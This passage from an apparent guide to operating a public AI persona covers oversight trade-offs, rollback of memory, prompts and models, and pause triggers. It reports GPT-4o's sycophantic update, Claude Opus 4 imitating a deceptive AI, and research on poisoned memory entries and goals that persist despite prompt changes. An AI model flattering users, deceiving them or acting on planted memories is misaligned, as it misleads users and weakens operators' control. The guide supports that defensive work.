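Full review would also change the persona. Reviewers accountable for every sentence have good reason to reject an odd joke or an unexpected opinion, because they may be blamed if it goes badly and get little credit if it goes well. Over time, Pip's public character would become whatever the reviewers felt safe approving. Anthropic tried to avoid this with its rule against editing and its high bar for vetoes, which are easier to maintain for one essay a week than for 5,000 replies a day. If the operator runs the account to see how an AI character gets on in open-ended conversation with the public, full review removes most of what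 the operator wanted to see.

As a compromise, Pip could answer 20 selected comments every evening, like a newspaper's letters page, and one person could read all the answers in 20 minutes. Passengers would lose the quick back-and-forth, but attackers would also have to wait a day to find out whether a trick had worked. This could suit a persona meant to entertain or think aloud in public, but it wouldn't help a passenger on the quay who wants to know whether the 8:15 is running.

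## Rollback: returning a persona to an earlier state

Deleting a bad reply rarely removes its cause, which may be a saved note, an edited instruction or the model itself. An operator can always withdraw the persona permanently, as Microsoft did with Tay. Rollback lets operators keep the persona running, but it depends on copies they made before anything went wrong.

### What to save

| Place | What to save | How to restore it | What is lost |
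|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Original messages, and everything the model read for each reply | Start with an empty context, or rebuild the thread without the bad messages | The persona's knowledge of the exchange so far |
| Long-term memory | Daily snapshots, plus the date and sources of every note | Load a snapshot and add back the sound notes written since | Good notes that nobody adds back |
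| System prompt and harness code | Every version, with its date, editor and reason | Put an earlier version back into service | Fixes made since then |
| Weights | The model file, or the exact version name if the model is rented | Switch back to the earlier version | Later improvements; a rented version may no longer exist |
| Public record | The operator's own copy of every reply | Impossible; the operator can only delete or correct replies | Control over copies and quotations |

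Saving only the published replies isn't enough. Fraile Navarro could trace the fault in the agent Paul because a backup of the whole machine had survived, including the session, the persona files and the harness code. The old delivery software would have silently dropped 9 of the 37 failed replies in the experiment and delivered another 19 without the stray system text that best revealed the fault.

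Restoring a snapshot can also bring back data that should stay deleted. If a passenger asked the ferry company on day 35 to erase a note about them, a snapshot from day 30 would still contain it. The company therefore needs to keep a separate list of deletions and reapply them after every restoration.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has given an unusually detailed account of a rollback. The company adjusted GPT-4o's default personality in periodic updates, and its April 2025 update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

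OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the others used in training. The update also changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

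For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering reply two points ahead. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest reply is ahead by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. At 60%, it is behind by 0.2 points, even though the scores from both signals are unchanged.

OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account gives the actual weights or reports testing the changes separately, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

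Before launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. In an A/B test, which compares versions on real users, the small group that tried the update seemed to like it. But the A/B test had much the same weakness as the new reward, because both relied on what users liked in the short term. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

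Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway because the user results were positive, and later called this "the wrong call". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the flattery contradicted the company's published rules for its models.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous model on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by 29 April and that paying users were due to get it later that day. OpenAI therefore took about three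 days from the start of the release to detect the problem and about five to reverse it completely.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would:

- let problems of behaviour, including personality, block a launch even when the A/B results were good;
- add sycophancy tests to its launch process;
- give more weight to the judgement of people who try the model by hand;
- sometimes let volunteers try an update before its release;
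- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

These measures didn't catch every later change in style. ChatGPT's liking for goblins began to spread that November.

Neither of OpenAI's accounts discusses what happened to conversations that were under way during the rollback. In those conversations, the restored model may have read several days of flattering replies from the version it replaced before writing its next reply.

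### Why restoring one part is not enough

A restored model can pick up a fault from the history it inherits, much as some of the radio hosts seemed to. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, tested this with agents that shopped, planned trips and searched the web over several linked sessions. Partway through, one model took over from another and received its full history. To measure the effect on a habit, such as how often the model mentions a budget, they calculated:

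π = (*v*ₓ→ᵧ − *v*ᵧ) / (*v*ₓ − *v*ᵧ)

Here *v*ₓ is the old model's usual level, *v*ᵧ is the new model's usual level, and *v*ₓ→ᵧ is the new model's level after it inherits the old model's history. A result of 0 means the history made no difference, and 1 means the new model fully matched the old one. In the shopping tests, Qwen3.5-27B normally talked about budgets and checking its work more than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B did. With the smaller model's history, its level dropped almost to that of the smaller model.

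Replacing the old sessions with summaries reduced the effect. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took over from the smaller Qwen model, summaries raised its average success rate from 38.6% to 43.8%, though it still did worse than with its own history. In tests with repeated swaps, summarising only the weaker model's sessions and keeping the stronger model's word for word beat passing on the full history every time. After a fault, an operator could similarly try summarising only what the faulty version wrote. However, these tests measured task success, and compaction did not reliably reduce persona drift in *ContextEcho*.

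Restoring the system prompt can also fail if the old history stays. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues had models run a simulated investment fund for profit, then changed the system prompt after 15 steps to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode, but Qwen3-235B and standard Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Paul, by contrast, returned to character once Fraile Navarro restored the description, even mid-conversation. An operator should therefore test a restored prompt on the model the persona uses, with the old history still in place.

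Weights and memory need separate repairs. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, withdrew information that an agent had both stored in memory and learned in training. When they repaired only the weights, 83.4% of later actions still used the withdrawn information because old notes remained available. Repairing only the memory stopped those actions but barely changed what the weights had learned. Doing both repairs fixed most of the problem. Even after a full repair, an agent can retrieve the same material from outside the system, as xAI found when Grok looked up the MechaHitler meme after the company had removed the faulty instructions.

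### Repairing memory

If the operator knows which entry is bad, deleting it usually works. In *MemPoison* (2026), agents returned to clean answers in more than 90% of cases after researchers deleted the planted entry and reran the memory search. In practice, the operator first has to find the entry and anything the model derived from it.

Zhao and colleagues call this second task the cascade update problem. If a false note goes into a weekly summary and the summary shapes three more notes, deleting the original leaves four bad entries. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries available after a correction, deletion or change of tools. Zhao and colleagues' method first withdraws every entry derived from the bad one, then rebuilds what it can from sound sources and returns only the entries that pass checks. This reduced exposure to zero, but only with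 a complete record of which entry came from which. When they removed just 1% of those links, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed available, because one missing link can hide every entry derived through it.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes the same point about reporting: a rollback is complete only for the descendants somebody has found. The method also loses a lot of good material. After deletions in a tool-use test, it returned only 22.4% of the entries it had considered for repair.

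Recording sources from the start makes the search easier. The researchers behind *Utility Under Attack* (2026) logged the identifier of every entry they planted, so they could return the memory to its exact clean state. They had the advantage of knowing which entries were bad. *memorywire* (2026) reports a harder test, in which seven recovery procedures tried to clean a memory containing 30 planted entries. The score was:

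*RC* = *H*(*E*, *U*) × *R*

*E* measures how much of the poison the procedure removes, *U* how much useful memory it keeps, and *R* how well it prevents the poison from returning. *H* is the harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low, so both doing nothing and wiping the memory score zero. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. Software that searched for suspicious content, namely commands and leaked secrets, scored 0.036 because the planted entries were plausible falsehoods.

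That winning procedure wouldn't suit Pip, since almost everything Pip remembers comes from strangers. The ferry company would need to record which comment each note came from, so that it could remove one person's contribution and keep the rest. Summaries need the same records. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) found that summarising can erase a claim's source while preserving its apparent authority, and that filtering by source afterwards fails.

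Some systems mark an outdated or suspicious entry as invalid instead of deleting it, which preserves evidence. This quarantine works only if the harness enforces it when reading from memory. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave memory systems a cancelled rule and its replacement. Two of the systems, one with a protective default switched off, returned the cancelled rule and ranked it above the current one. Agents then acted on the cancelled rule in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. An instruction to disregard outdated facts reduced this only to 37.2%. When the software removed the cancelled rules before the model could read them, agents never acted on them.

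Asking the persona to clean up its own memory is unreliable. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) tested this in 24 combinations of harness, model and memory system. On average, the agents removed the planted content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, kept all the good memories they needed in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. The best combination succeeded 93% of the time and the worst 21%. Both used the same memory system, so an operator can't judge its own set-up by which memory system it uses.

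A repair can also appear to work and then fail. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) traced which steps had depended on a known bad memory and reran only those that affected the answer. This produced a correct answer in 85.3% of 150 cases, compared with 40.7% after wiping the memory. But when they asked the question again in a fresh session, the fault returned in 26.6% of the repaired cases. Rerunning nearly all the steps lowered this to 7.1% but took about four times as many model calls. Their method cannot undo effects outside the system, such as a payment or a published post.

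*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a gentler approach, in which suspicious entries fade while good ones grow stronger. With a public persona, however, a fading entry can still mislead strangers.

### What remains in public

Restoring a snapshot does not remove copies that other people have made of the persona's replies. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages, says it cannot edit its archive files after publication, and AI developers use these archives for training. According to PPC Land, an investigation by The Atlantic found that none of the content files appeared to have changed since 2016, despite publishers' requests for removal. Common Crawl denies misleading publishers and says it responds to requests within the limits of the format. If its crawler copied one of Pip's replies on day 35, deleting the reply on day 41 would keep it out of later crawls but would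 not remove it from the earlier one.

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's research, probably because it had trained on published transcripts of that research. The system card, which Willison quotes, says that extra training "largely—but not completely" removed the behaviour. Anthropic then began marking the transcripts it publishes with canary strings, which let developers find the text and leave it out of training. The ferry company could add similar markers to its own archive of Pip's replies, but not to other people's screenshots of them.

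### A worked rollback

On day 31, a passenger comments that the ferry company refunds anyone who misses the boat. This is false, but Pip saves it as a note, and that night the harness merges the note into a summary about refunds. On day 40, the ticket office reports that several people have demanded refunds and quoted Pip.

The company pauses Pip's publishing and posts a notice that staff will answer urgent questions. It also stops new notes and the nightly summaries, which could spread the error. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the repair took about half as long when the affected entries were left in use, but all of them remained available until it was finished.

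Before changing anything, staff copy the persona's memory, the system prompt, the harness code, the model's version name, and the full input and output for every reply. Otherwise the repair could destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

**Choosing the snapshot.** The harness saves the memory at the end of each day. Staff load one of these snapshots into a private copy of Pip and ask several times about missed sailings. If all the answers are right, they try a later day, and if any are wrong, an earlier one. Each test halves the remaining range, so 40 snapshots need at most six tests. Pip answers correctly with the day 30 snapshot but not with the one from day 31. Staff then use the logs for day 31 to find the comment.

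**Removing derived memories.** Pip has saved 450 notes since day 30, and restoring the old snapshot alone would lose them all. Staff therefore start with that snapshot and add back the later notes that are sound. They leave out the 18 notes that the source records trace to the comment. Another 40 have incomplete records, so someone reads each one before deciding whether to restore it. The remaining 392 go back automatically. Deleting the 18 notes from the current memory would be quicker, but it would leave in place any note that depends on the comment without a record of it.

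Staff restore only the memory to day 30, because the company fixed an unrelated fault in the harness on day 35 and restoring the whole server would undo that fix. They also set the harness to leave out Pip's wrong replies when it fetches old threads, so that Pip doesn't read them again.

**Running drift probes.** Staff put the usual questions to the repaired Pip and compare the answers with those from the day 30 snapshot. They also ask about missed sailings, both in new conversations and in copies of the affected threads. If the fault still produced a wrong answer 70% of the time, the chance of five right answers in a row would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. A weaker fault takes more questions to rule out. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one error from a fault that occurs with probability *p*, they need:

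*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a fault that affects 5% of answers about refunds, *n* is 59. Choosing questions at random would require a much larger *n*. If only one question in 50 concerned refunds, even the original fault would affect just 1.4% of all answers, and *n* would be 213.

**Reopening in stages.** On day 41, Pip answers only questions about sailing times. On day 43 it returns to other subjects, but a staff member approves each reply about refunds. That check ends on day 50 if Pip has made no further errors. If Pip fails a probe at any stage, it goes back to the previous one.

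**Publishing a correction.** At seven wrong answers a day, Pip would have misled about 63 people in nine days. The company replies under each wrong answer and publishes a notice that gives the dates, the cause and a contact for anyone who relied on the advice. The notice should begin with "Missed sailings are not refundable", because a headline that repeated the false promise could turn up in a later search and cause Pip to repeat the error.

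### When to pause and who decides

An operator should settle the triggers before it needs them. For Pip, they might look like this:

| Signal | Response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| No persona description in the model's input | Block the reply | The harness |
| Ten or more flagged replies in an hour | Pause the account | The harness |
| Pip claims to be human, or gives dangerous advice | Pause the account | Anyone on duty |
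| Probe answers fall outside their normal range two days running | Investigate while the account stays open | The person responsible for Pip's character |
| A member of staff thinks Pip seems wrong, without any figures | Read a sample of replies within a day | Any member of staff |

In the earlier moderation example, the classifier flagged about 55 replies a day, or 2.3 an hour. If flags arrived independently and at a constant rate, chance alone would produce ten or more in an hour only about once a year. With the fault that raised the daily total to 520, there would usually be ten flags within half an hour. Real traffic has busy periods, so the threshold should rise and fall with the usual number of replies for that time of day.

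The last row of the table is there because of a mistake OpenAI made. OpenAI's testers had noticed something that did not show up in the figures, but the company was not required to look further.

At night, whoever is on duty should be able to pause Pip without asking permission. A mistaken pause leaves some passengers without an answer until morning, whereas waiting for permission could leave a harmful fault running for hours. The same person shouldn't be able to edit the system prompt alone. OpenAI's late-night prompt change reduced the harm, but a different night-time edit, made without review, started Grok talking about "white genocide". Restoring memory or an older model can wait until two people agree, one who understands the software and one who knows the character.

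The second person is there partly to protect changes worth keeping. By day 40, Pip may have learned the regulars' names and developed a running joke about a seagull. Neither is a fault, but both would look like drift in a comparison with launch day. Every month, the company could review a sample of replies, write the habits it wants to keep into the persona description, and record a new baseline for the probes. A later rollback would then preserve those habits. The reviewer shouldn't rely only on the regulars' opinions, because regulars may be attached to habits that put other passengers off.

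When a persona drifts slowly, there may be no clean snapshot to restore. If Pip grew slightly more sarcastic each week, there would be no clear day when the problem began, and restoring the June snapshot would erase everything it had since learned about the new timetable. It would make more sense to keep the memory, remove only the notes that encourage sarcasm, and add an instruction about that habit.
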